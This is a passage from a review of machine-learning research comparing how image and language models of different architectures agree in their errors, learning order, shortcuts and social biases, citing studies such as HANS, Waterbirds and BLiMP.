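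| Model compared with ResNet-50 | Training | Only one model right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with another seed | ImageNet labels | 8.5% | 0.77 |
| MobileNet-V2, convolutional | ImageNet labels | 10.3% | 0.71 |
| Inception-V3, convolutional | ImageNet labels | 12.7% | 0.64 |
| ViT-B/16, transformer | ImageNet labels | 14.7% | 0.60 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet, different objective | 12.8% | 0.65 |
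| CLIP-L | Pictures with text | 21.4% | 0.41 |
| ALIGN | Pictures with text | 23.0% | 0.37 |

Architecture matters more than the seed here. Every new architecture disagreed with ResNet-50 more than a rerun did, and the transformer disagreed the most, by 6.2 percentage points more than a rerun. CLIP and ALIGN, which had both different data and a different objective, disagreed by about 13 and 14.5 points more than a rerun. SimCLR, which was trained on ImageNet photographs with a different objective, disagreed with ResNet-50 no more than some convolutional networks did. This suggests that the data account for much of the larger gap for CLIP and ALIGN, although the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

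These results conflict less with those of Meding and colleagues than they appear to. DenseNet-121, the new architecture in the main ResNet-18 experiment, was one of the closer networks here too, with 10.8% disagreement and a kappa of about 0.71. Training settings probably explain part of the remaining difference. Changing only ResNet-50's hyperparameters raised disagreement to as much as 11.3%, more than switching to MobileNet-V2 did. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also trained only some of their models and collected the others.

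Vision transformers don't always differ from ResNet-50 more than other convolutional networks do. A smaller transformer, first trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, disagreed with ResNet-50 on 12.5% of photographs, slightly less often than the convolutional network Inception-V3 did. However, this transformer differed from the larger one in training data as well as size.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested whether the differences were useful by combining the predictions of two models. Two ResNet-50s with different seeds reached 77.3% accuracy together. Pairing ResNet-50 with the ViT-B/16 transformer raised this to 78.9%, and pairing it with ALIGN raised it to 83.4%, although neither partner alone was more accurate than ResNet-50. The kinds of photographs on which models differed also depended on what had changed between them. A version of CLIP did better on human-made objects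 and ResNet-50 did better on nature, but the convolutional network that the researchers examined in the same way showed no such pattern.

Another weakness of comparing transformers with ResNets is that ResNets are an older design, and transformers usually benefit from newer training methods. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) therefore compared a vision transformer with a ConvNeXt of similar size. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that matches the performance of transformers. Both models had trained on the larger version of ImageNet and then on the standard one, and both reached 85.5% accuracy. A second pair, trained on the same 400 million pictures with text, reached 66.3% and 67.0%.

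They used ImageNet-X, which has human annotations for sixteen ways a photograph can be unusual, such as its lighting, the object's pose or something blocking the view. For each type of unusualness, they divided the model's error rate on the affected photographs by its overall error rate. The two networks trained on labels had similar ratios except for unusual style and objects blocked by a person. The pair trained with text differed on style, darkness and photographs with multiple objects. All four models had their highest ratio on objects with an unusual texture.

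The designs did differ on other tests. The transformers relied on shape more than the ConvNeXts did when shape and texture conflicted, though the gap was much smaller for the pair trained with text. ConvNeXt did better on almost every kind of variation in a set of computer-generated images. Its confidence also matched its accuracy better than the transformer's did when both had trained on labels. Earlier work had found the opposite, which Vishniakov and colleagues attribute to that work's use of older convolutional networks such as ResNet. At least some supposed differences between convolutional networks and transformers therefore hold only for particular generations of each.

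That is a reason to be cautious about all the numbers above, which come from networks designed between 2012 and 2022. The ConvNeXt study is the fairest comparison of a convolutional network and a transformer, but it measured which types of photographs each tended to misclassify, not whether they misclassified the same photographs.

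## Whether different networks learn things in the same order

All the comparisons of image classifiers above used finished networks. Researchers can also save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and look at what it gets right at each stage. This lets them compare a network that learns quickly with one that learns slowly at points where the two perform equally well. It also shows whether two designs that end up behaving alike learned things in the same order.

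### Three kinds of language model on the same text

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer of the Pythia design, the state-space model Mamba, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. The models had 130 to 169 million weights. Each design was trained six times, with six random seeds, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Runs with the same seed received the same passages at the same steps, so they differed in little except architecture and the hyperparameters that normally go with it.

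The researchers tested the checkpoints on about 78,000 words, each in an ordinary sentence that did not occur in the training text. For each word, they took the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it and compared this with three simple predictors. One was the word's frequency, meaning how common it is in the training text regardless of context. Another was its n-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the $n-1$ words before it:

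$$p(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1}\dots w_{i-1}) = \frac{c(w_{i-n+1}\dots w_i)}{c(w_{i-n+1}\dots w_{i-1})}$$

Here $c$ is the number of times a sequence occurs. With $n = 3$, the probability of "coffee" after "cup of" is the count of "cup of coffee" divided by the count of "cup of." If the full sequence never occurs, the calculation drops the earliest word and multiplies the new estimate by 0.4. The last predictor was semantic similarity, which is how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. "Nurse" scores high in a sentence about hospitals even if the exact phrase is rare.

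Michaelov and colleagues found that transformers, Mamba and RWKV all learned in the same order. The models' predictions first came to resemble word frequency, then the probabilities of two-word sequences, then those of longer ones. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) had already described this progression in a transformer.

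The predictors overlap, since common words also tend to have high n-gram probabilities. To separate their effects, the researchers fitted a regression that used frequency, five-word sequences and semantic similarity together. They describe three phases: the weight on frequency climbs to a peak, then it falls while the weight on five-word sequences climbs, and finally both level off. Semantic similarity matters from early in training to the end.

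They ran the same analysis on existing transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights, which brought the total to 1,418 checkpoints. When the effect of frequency was at its peak, the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in a model's log-probabilities. This share then dropped, most for the largest models, but after the earliest training steps it never fell below 50%.

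Michaelov and colleagues also compared the three designs directly. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities of different runs had a correlation of at least 0.93, both within an architecture and between architectures. Similar curves alone would be weak evidence that the models behave alike, because two models can each have a correlation of 0.7 with five-word sequences and no correlation with each other.

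Early in training, a correlation that high may reflect little more than word frequency. If the predictors explain 95% of the variance in two models in the same way, the models' correlation will be about 0.95 even if they have nothing else in common. The same correlation is more informative later in training. If the predictors explain only 70% of the variance, the unexplained parts must have a correlation of about 0.77 for the total to reach 0.93.

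The 0.93 is a minimum across both reruns and different architectures, so it doesn't show how much architecture adds to the differences caused by the random seed. It also covers only the probability given to the word that actually came next. Two models might both give that word a probability of 20% and still disagree about which word is most likely. The study is therefore good evidence that the models learn in a similar order, but it can't show that they end up making the same mistakes.

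The Mamba and RWKV models were also small, and they trained on only about 2 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the Pythia models. The n-grams were at most five words long. Architectures could still diverge later in training, when models learn things that short sequences don't capture.

### The task or the dataset?

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the largest influence on these phases, and perhaps the decisive one, whereas Betker claims that the dataset is decisive. Their transformers went through the same phases whether they were trained on OpenWebText or on The Pile, a different collection of text. The timing did vary. Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase sooner than smaller ones, but with GPT-2, another transformer, the smaller of the two sizes got there sooner.

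The evidence that the task sets the phases is indirect, however, because every model in the study had the same task. The two datasets may also be too similar to test the effect of data properly, since the results hardly changed when the researchers took their word counts from the dataset that a model had *not* trained on. A more drastic change to the data would surely matter. If the words in every document were in random order, a model would gain nothing by moving on from word frequency to longer sequences, whatever its task. The phases probably depend on both the task and the structure that all ordinary text shares. Even if the task sets the phases, the dataset determines which words a model expects, because it supplies the word counts.

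An earlier experiment did vary the task. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained two transformers and two LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same books and Wikipedia articles. One model of each design predicted a word from the words before it, and the other used the words on both sides. For 611 common words, they found the point in training at which each model was halfway between random guessing and its best performance on that word.

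Word frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the four models learned words, compared with about 1% in children. All four first based their predictions on word frequency and then, loosely, on two-word sequences, so this early progression doesn't require training on next-word prediction.

Chang and Bergen found one difference that followed the task rather than the architecture. The two models that used only preceding words, a transformer and an LSTM, learned nouns and function words such as "the" later than verbs and adjectives, after accounting for word frequency. The two models that used the words on both sides showed no such effect. Another difference may come from the architecture, because every model except the LSTM that used only preceding words took longer to learn words that appear in longer sentences.

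### Grammar and other skills

Networks should learn frequent words early under almost any account of learning, so a shared order of grammatical skills is more informative than a shared order of words. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) used 67 grammar tests, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one with an error, and a model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

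Two GPT-2 transformers that differed only in size had similar strengths and weaknesses at every stage of training. When they were equally good at predicting text, their scores on the 67 tests had a correlation above 0.9, and they tended to pass and fail on the same sentence pairs, with an average kappa of 0.83. But the evidence on other architectures comes mostly from finished models that other groups had trained on different data, including an LSTM and Transformer-XL, a transformer with a longer memory. Their scores had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 with those of the small GPT-2.

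The small GPT-2 resembled the LSTM more than it resembled a large GPT-2. The large GPT-2 was still the least similar after Choshen and colleagues retrained the small model on web pages. They did this because the large GPT-2 had learned from web pages, while the small model and the LSTM had both learned largely from Wikipedia. Overall performance seemed to matter more than design. As the small model improved, its similarity to each of the others peaked at about the point where their average scores matched.

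This pattern didn't hold for models that only count five-word sequences. Even when they used the same text as GPT-2, they weren't most similar to it when their average scores matched its own. The dataset alone therefore doesn't determine the order in which a model learns grammar, and neural networks must share some bias that the counting models lack.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, extended this work to 91 tasks, from copying a string of letters to translation and arithmetic. They followed ten transformers from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights and different training data. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when the model first reached 80% accuracy on each. Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation between rankings averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. It was 0.87 between Amber, which trained mainly on ordinary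 language, and Crystal, whose training data included much more computer code.

The result depends heavily on what counts as learning a task. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed share of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5 and the lowest to 0.08. They argue that this second measure is misleading, because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the first measure may overstate how similar the orders are. It put tasks that a model never learned at the bottom of that model's ranking, so two models' rankings matched more closely if they failed on the same hard tasks. All ten models were also transformers, so the study is better evidence about the effect of data than about the effect of architecture.

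### Which images networks learn first

With image classifiers, researchers can make a finer comparison by recording when a network learns each photograph. *Let's Agree to Agree* did this with 27 copies of ResNet-50, 22 of AlexNet and 6 of DenseNet, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. It scored each photograph by the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over all of training, so photographs learned early scored high.

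Two groups of 13 ResNet-50s learned photographs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet. AlexNet was much less accurate than the other two, which may partly explain its lower correlation. ResNet-50 first learned the photographs that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

These correlations are between group averages, and averaging removes much of the randomness of single runs. By the standard formula for averages, a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of 13 ResNet-50s implies a correlation of roughly 0.9 between two individual ones. Changing from ResNet-50 to DenseNet evidently has a small effect compared with the variation between reruns.

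As with the language models, the order depends on the learner as well as the data. The researchers trained AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers and isn't a neural network, on CIFAR-10. The order in which it learned the images had a correlation of only 0.35 with a convolutional network's order. AdaBoost's lower accuracy doesn't seem to be the reason, because when the researchers gave it features from a trained neural network, it became much more accurate but the correlation fell to 0.05.

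Neural networks don't always learn examples in the same order either. The researchers built one dataset of striped patches in 12 overlapping categories and another of points from two overlapping clouds, and they gave random labels to photographs of small mammals. In all three cases, even networks with the same architecture learned the examples in different orders. But the researchers found no natural dataset where this happened. A common order seems to require both a neural network and data structured so that learning some examples helps with learning others.

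### Paths through prediction space

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, went beyond convolutional networks to include fully connected networks and vision transformers. They trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimizer, hyperparameters and random seed, and saved 151,407 checkpoints. They measured the distance between two checkpoints $u$ and $v$ by comparing their probabilities for every label $c$ on each of $N$ images:

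$$d(u,v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

The distance between two checkpoints is 0 if they give identical probabilities on every image, and it grows as their predictions diverge. The researchers then made a map that placed checkpoints with similar predictions close together. An exact map could need many thousands of dimensions, but three captured 76% of the structure of the distances on the training images and 63% on the test images. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, the figure was 84%.

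The paths have to start and finish close together, because untrained networks give every label about the same probability and successful ones end up near the correct labels on the training images. But the paths also bend in similar ways in between. None took the most direct route, on which the network would improve on every image at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that the detour may come from learning easy images early and confusing ones late.

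Architecture still mattered more than anything else they varied. When they grouped the paths by similarity, the groups mostly corresponded to architectures, and fully connected networks and vision transformers followed different paths from convolutional ones. The optimizer mattered second most, and the random seed made little difference. The paths were further apart on the test images, where the typical error rate ranged from about 10% for a large ResNet to 40% for a fully connected network. Networks can therefore share a low-dimensional region and still behave quite differently at the end of training. The map shows the broad course of training, but two networks close together on it can still misclassify different images.

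### Skills that depend on the design

The designs can differ more sharply on narrower tasks. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) used an artificial task in which a model must recall items from earlier in its input. Hyena, a sequence model based on long convolutions, improved smoothly until it solved the task. A transformer with one attention layer barely improved in accuracy, and its loss stayed almost flat except for one sudden change.

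In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a subtler difference in how networks represent numbers internally, which may not show in their outputs. They trained a transformer, an LSTM and a newer recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet on the same 10 billion tokens. All three developed number representations with patterns that repeat at intervals of 2, 5 and 10. The frequencies of numbers in the text have the same patterns, so a network can learn them from frequency alone.

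Fu and colleagues then tested whether a simple classifier could work out a number's last digit from these representations. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 85 with the transformer and 78 with Gated DeltaNet, but did no better than guessing with the LSTM. The LSTM's representations became usable only when the researchers added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer.

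## Shortcuts and social biases picked up from the data

One possible reason networks with different architectures make the same mistakes is that they learn the same shortcuts. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues suspected this of image classifiers. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the task people meant to teach. For example, if most photographs of waterbirds show water, a classifier can label most of them correctly from the background alone.

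Besides correlating with the label, a shortcut usually has to be easier to learn than the intended feature, so that the network learns it first. The usual classification objective then does little to correct this. On each example, it pushes up the correct label's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. Once the background alone has raised p from 0.5, a guess between two labels, to 0.99, the push is only a fiftieth as strong, and little pressure remains to learn about beaks and feet. The push stays strong only on photographs with misleading backgrounds, and there may be very few of them.

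This argument applies to any architecture trained with that objective. But architectures may differ in which features they learn easily and in how much they learn from the few examples that contradict a shortcut.

### An artificial shortcut

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deliberately created shortcuts by adding a pattern to every training image. The patterns were too faint for people to notice and were similar within each category. They were simple enough for a linear model, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, to tell the categories apart. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a linear model reached only 50% accuracy, even on the images it was trained on. The researchers then trained four convolutional networks on the altered images and tested them on unaltered ones.

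| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, planted shortcut | 100 ImageNet categories, ordinary training | 100 ImageNet categories, planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 91.3% | 28.3% | 79.1% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 13.5% | 79.7% | 11.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 14.9% | 82.4% | 10.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.0% | 10.6% | 82.9% | 14.7% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the ImageNet categories, so all four networks learned very little about the objects in the images. VGG-11 held up best on CIFAR-10 but worst on ImageNet, which suggests that none of these designs is generally more resistant. The comparison didn't include a transformer.

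The shortcut was so damaging partly because every training image contained it. When Yu and colleagues altered only half of the CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 reached 92.9% accuracy, about the same as when it trained on the unaltered half alone. The patterns also had to keep working after the random cropping and flipping that are standard in training. Patterns made of 8-pixel blocks did, but patterns in which each pixel varied separately did not, and the network stayed accurate.

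Shortcuts in real datasets do have exceptions, and researchers use these exceptions to detect the shortcuts. They build a test in which the shortcut often points to the wrong answer, then measure how far each network's accuracy falls.

### Word overlap in language tasks

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known test of this kind for language. It covers natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge." A model could get this right by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second, but that rule gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge."

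The rule works well on MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. They trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs on which the rule is wrong half the time. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule, one where the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, and one where it is a complete grammatical unit within the first. The last three columns of the table give accuracy on pairs where the rule is wrong.

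| Model | How it processes a sentence | MNLI | Same words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | Words without their order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | Recurrent, word by word | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | Recurrent, phrase by phrase | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | Transformer | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50%. On pairs where the rule gives the right answer, every model scored at least 93%. Because HANS has only two possible answers, models that miss the same pair give the same wrong answer. The first two models each missed at least 97% of the pairs in every column, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 94% of the pairs in each.

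The differences between the models are harder to interpret. SPINN receives each sentence already divided into phrases, which probably helped it with the narrower versions of the rule. Only BERT had trained on a huge amount of other text before MNLI, so its advantage may not come from the transformer design. Reruns of the same model can also score differently on HANS, and the table has only one score for each model.

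McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. ESIM, SPINN and BERT now scored between 90% and 100% on the pairs they had previously gotten wrong. These three architectures could evidently represent the right answer all along, but training on MNLI alone did too little to favor it over the rule.

Reading comprehension systems had shown a similar weakness two years earlier. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested sixteen published systems on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For example, one question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph contained the answer, John Elway. The added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback named Jeff Dean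 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV," and a leading system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

The table shows F1 scores for some of the systems when all of them received the same added sentences. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| System | Original paragraphs | With added sentence | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 61% |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 59% |
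| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79.1 | 55.3 | 70% |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 55% |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 65% |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 60% |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 96% |

All sixteen systems kept between 55% and 71% of their scores. Logistic regression, which isn't a neural network, was in the middle of this range. The shortcut therefore seems to come from SQuAD, where a sentence that shares words with the question usually contains the answer. Mnemonic Reader did somewhat better than the rest, and Jia and Liang suggest that a layer connecting distant parts of the paragraph may have helped it.

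The researchers also picked sentences to fool one system and tried them on others. A single BiDAF model scored 45.7 with randomly chosen sentences and 40.3 with sentences picked to fool Match-LSTM, so the two systems tended to fail on the same sentences.

Ten-word strings that didn't have to make sense gave a different result. BiDAF scored only 4.8 with strings designed to fool it, but 57.1 with strings designed to fool Match-LSTM. An ensemble of BiDAF models scored 46.4 with the strings designed to fool the single model, so the difference isn't mainly due to architecture. Many systems seem to share weaknesses that reflect a regularity in the data, while more arbitrary weaknesses can vary even between models of the same design.

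All of these systems are now obsolete, so their scores don't show how often current language models rely on word overlap. The first improvements on these tests came largely from models that were better overall. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) got its best results on the same tests from a version of BERT with extra training on slightly altered inputs. It attributes these results largely to better performance on ordinary questions rather than greater resistance to distracting sentences.

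### Backgrounds and textures

Image classifiers learn shortcuts from backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The new background came either from the same category as the object, such as one insect's surroundings behind another insect, or from a random category. The drop in accuracy from same-category to random backgrounds measures how much a network relies on the background.

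The drop ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 percentage points for five convolutional networks trained on all of ImageNet, and from 12.6 to 22.0 points for five trained only on the images in nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. ResNet-50 was in both sets, with a drop of 6.0 points in the first and 14.3 in the second. Changing the training set therefore changed ResNet-50's drop by about as much as the full range across architectures within each set. Some of that range may reflect differences in accuracy, since more accurate networks tended to rely less on backgrounds.

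Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain why training on all of ImageNet helped. More images made no noticeable difference, and finer categories reduced the drop by only 2.3 points. But they almost eliminated the drop in a ResNet-50 by training it on objects with random backgrounds, which broke the correlation directly.

Texture is a more disputed case. The cue-conflict images described earlier showed that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, while people go by shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether convolution itself causes this tendency. They measured shape bias, which is how often a network picks the shape's category when it picks either the shape's or the texture's.

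An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, and a version with attention in place of every convolutional layer had 20.2%. CORnet-S, which is modeled on the primate visual system, had 20.3%. Architecture made some difference, since VGG-16 had a shape bias of 11.2% and AlexNet 28.2%, but data augmentation had a larger effect. In another test, Hermann and colleagues distorted colors, added blur and noise, cropped the images less severely and trained for longer. Together, these changes raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

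Whether this supports Betker depends on whether augmentation counts as part of the dataset. Augmentation changes the images a network trains on, but engineers usually treat it as part of the training recipe, and two laboratories with the same photographs could easily choose different augmentations.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the cue-conflict test is misleading because its images have texture all over the background as well as on the object, which gives the texture's category an unfair advantage. They instead removed one feature at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy each network kept. They removed texture by smoothing the surfaces, and disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the squares.

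| Network | Accuracy kept without texture | Accuracy kept without local shape |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| ConvNeXt | 91% | 61% |
| EfficientNet, convolutional | 89% | 24% |
| ViT, transformer | 92% | 64% |
| CLIP, transformer | 95% | 76% |
| People | 98% | 76% |

By this measure, the networks rely on local shape much more than on texture. With modern training, ResNet-50 nearly matched the transformer, so the training recipe mattered much more here than switching from convolution to attention. EfficientNet still relied heavily on local shape, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that architecture or limited capacity may explain such cases. But they downloaded most of the networks already trained, so the networks also differ in training recipe and sometimes in training data. Some modern recipes also hide parts of the training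 images, which may prepare a network for shuffled squares.

The researchers then trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, on different kinds of images. Models trained on everyday photographs relied mostly on local shape, while those trained on medical images relied more on color and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. The training data can therefore change which features an architecture uses. But not all of these features are shortcuts. Color can be a real sign of disease in a photograph of skin, and a field may have little besides its texture to identify it.

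### Transformers, convolutional networks and pretraining

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that architecture matters. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs cut-out waterbirds mostly with water backgrounds and landbirds mostly with land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network's worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

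Each network trained first on either standard ImageNet or a version about ten times as large, then on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a transformer with 22 million weights and a convolutional network with 24 million.

| First training set | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ImageNet | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| Standard ImageNet | 46.7% | 63.5% |

The transformer scored about 10 points higher than the other architecture when both were first trained on the larger dataset, and about 17 points lower when both were first trained on the standard one. The first training set therefore determined which architecture was more resistant to the shortcut, but neither set made the two behave alike. Changing the first training set shifted the transformer's score by 39 points and the other architecture's by 12.

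Worst-group accuracy exaggerates the difference in reliance on backgrounds because it also depends on how well a network recognizes birds. Ghosal and colleagues therefore pasted each bird onto both water and land and measured how often a network that labeled the bird correctly on one background gave the same label on the other. When the first stage of training used the larger dataset, the transformer was consistent 93.3% of the time and the convolutional network 88.9%. With the standard dataset, the figures were 74.3% and 78.7%. The ranking still reverses, but each gap is only 4.4 points. The two transformers also had different augmentation in the first stage, which may explain part of the change.

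Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformer's advantage to attention across the whole image. When they let each patch attend only to nearby patches, worst-group accuracy fell. But they applied this restriction only after training, and changing a trained network this way could easily lower its accuracy for other reasons. Training networks with the restriction from the start would be a better test.

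A classifier can learn a social bias in the same way that it learns to rely on an image's background. Ghosal and colleagues trained six networks to recognize gray hair in photographs of celebrities, using data in which 80% of the gray-haired people were men. All the networks had first trained on the larger ImageNet. Their average accuracy was between 96% and 97%, but accuracy on the group each network classified worst was 3 to 9 points lower. This worst-group accuracy was 94.1% for the largest transformer and 89.8% for the largest convolutional network. Both types of network seem to have learned the association between gray hair and men, although some groups may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

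### Biases in language models

Language models acquire biases over at least two stages, pretraining on a large body of text and finetuning on a smaller set of instructions and responses. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigates which stage matters more. It tests for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. Several are social, such as stereotyping and favoring one's own group.

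Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. To test for anchoring, for example, one version asks only what level of funding to choose. The other first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. If the second version leads to higher answers, the model gets a positive score, up to 1.

The researchers finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction datasets as well as their own, using three random seeds for each combination. They then compared the resulting models on 32 scores. Models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data. The random seed had a smaller effect.

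This result fits Betker's claim only if "dataset" means mainly the pretraining data. The experiment also can't separate the effects of those data from the effects of architecture. OLMo and T5 are both transformers, but T5 has one set of layers for processing the input and another for generating the output, while OLMo uses a single set for both. They also differ in size and pretraining objective. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are much more similar. That makes architecture a less likely explanation, although a proper test would pretrain different architectures on the same text.

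### When architecture changes the shortcut

Architecture can change which shortcuts are available by preventing a network from using some of the information in its input. The Decomposable Attention model in the HANS experiment ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor." When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the training data, Decomposable Attention reached only 26% on the pairs that merely share words, while the other three models reached at least 90%. Among image classifiers, BagNet-9 similarly ignores how the parts of an image are arranged.

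Most of the other architectures here can use both the shortcut and the intended feature. They differ in how strongly they rely on the shortcut, which depends partly on how much they learn from counterexamples. Ghosal and colleagues removed up to 90% of the 56 Waterbirds images that showed waterbirds on land. The convolutional network's accuracy on such images fell almost to chance, while the transformer's fell less. Both had first trained on the larger ImageNet, so the transformer might lose this advantage with less pretraining.

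Adding counterexamples to the training data may not stop a network from relying on shortcuts, because it can learn a new one from them. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with distracting sentences at the end, and its score on their test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distracting sentence to the beginning and changed the type of wrong answer it contained, the retrained model's score fell to 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual wrong answers.

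McCoy and colleagues compared how far such corrections spread in different architectures. They retrained their four models with most types of HANS pairs and tested them on the few types they had left out. In one of the omitted types, the first sentence is like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker," and the second is like "The lawyer saw the banker," which doesn't follow. BERT got 98% of these pairs right, and none of the other models got more than 5%. On another omitted type, in which the first sentence is passive, all four scored 0%. The same counterexamples thus weakened the overlap rule much more broadly in BERT than in the other models, though this may be due to BERT's pretraining rather than its architecture.

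## Language models of different design trained on the same text

The BERT results couldn't separate the effects of design from those of pretraining. Doing that requires training language models of different designs on the same text from the start. Michaelov and colleagues did this with small models, but their results are mainly about the order in which the models learn things.

### Grammar tests

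In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) introduced the 67 grammar tests that Choshen and colleagues later used. They gave the tests to several trained models, including an LSTM and Transformer-XL. These two had almost the same overall accuracy, 69.8% and 69.6%, and their accuracies across the 67 tests correlated at 0.9.

Warstadt and colleagues suggest that the high correlation may reflect similar training data. The LSTM was trained on 83 million tokens of English Wikipedia, and Transformer-XL on 103 million. GPT-2, also a transformer, was trained on roughly 8 billion tokens of web pages and had an overall accuracy of 81.5%. The two transformers differed much more in overall accuracy than the LSTM and Transformer-XL did.

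The LSTM and Transformer-XL had different weaknesses. On irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken," the LSTM scored 89% and Transformer-XL 78%. On sentences that leave out a repeated noun, the LSTM scored 68% and Transformer-XL 77%. A distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake," lowered the LSTM's score by 20 points and Transformer-XL's by only 5. But it lowered the score of GPT-2, also a transformer, by 22 points, so this isn't simply a difference between recurrent networks and transformers.

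The researchers also retrained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on samples of the same text, from 125,000 to 64 million tokens. Each doubling of the text improved the LSTM's accuracy on pronouns such as "themselves" by about 6.2 percentage points and Transformer-XL's by 5.5. For matching "that" or "those" to a noun, the gains were 4.3 and 4.1 points. Both models gained only about 0.4 points per doubling on the rules that exclude questions like "Which is John fixing bikes?" When trained on the same text, the two designs did well and badly on much the same parts of grammar.

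These results do not show that the models misjudged the same sentences, and the tests have limited variety. *BLiMP*'s sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes them for repetitive structure and implausible meanings.

### Three designs at eight billion weights

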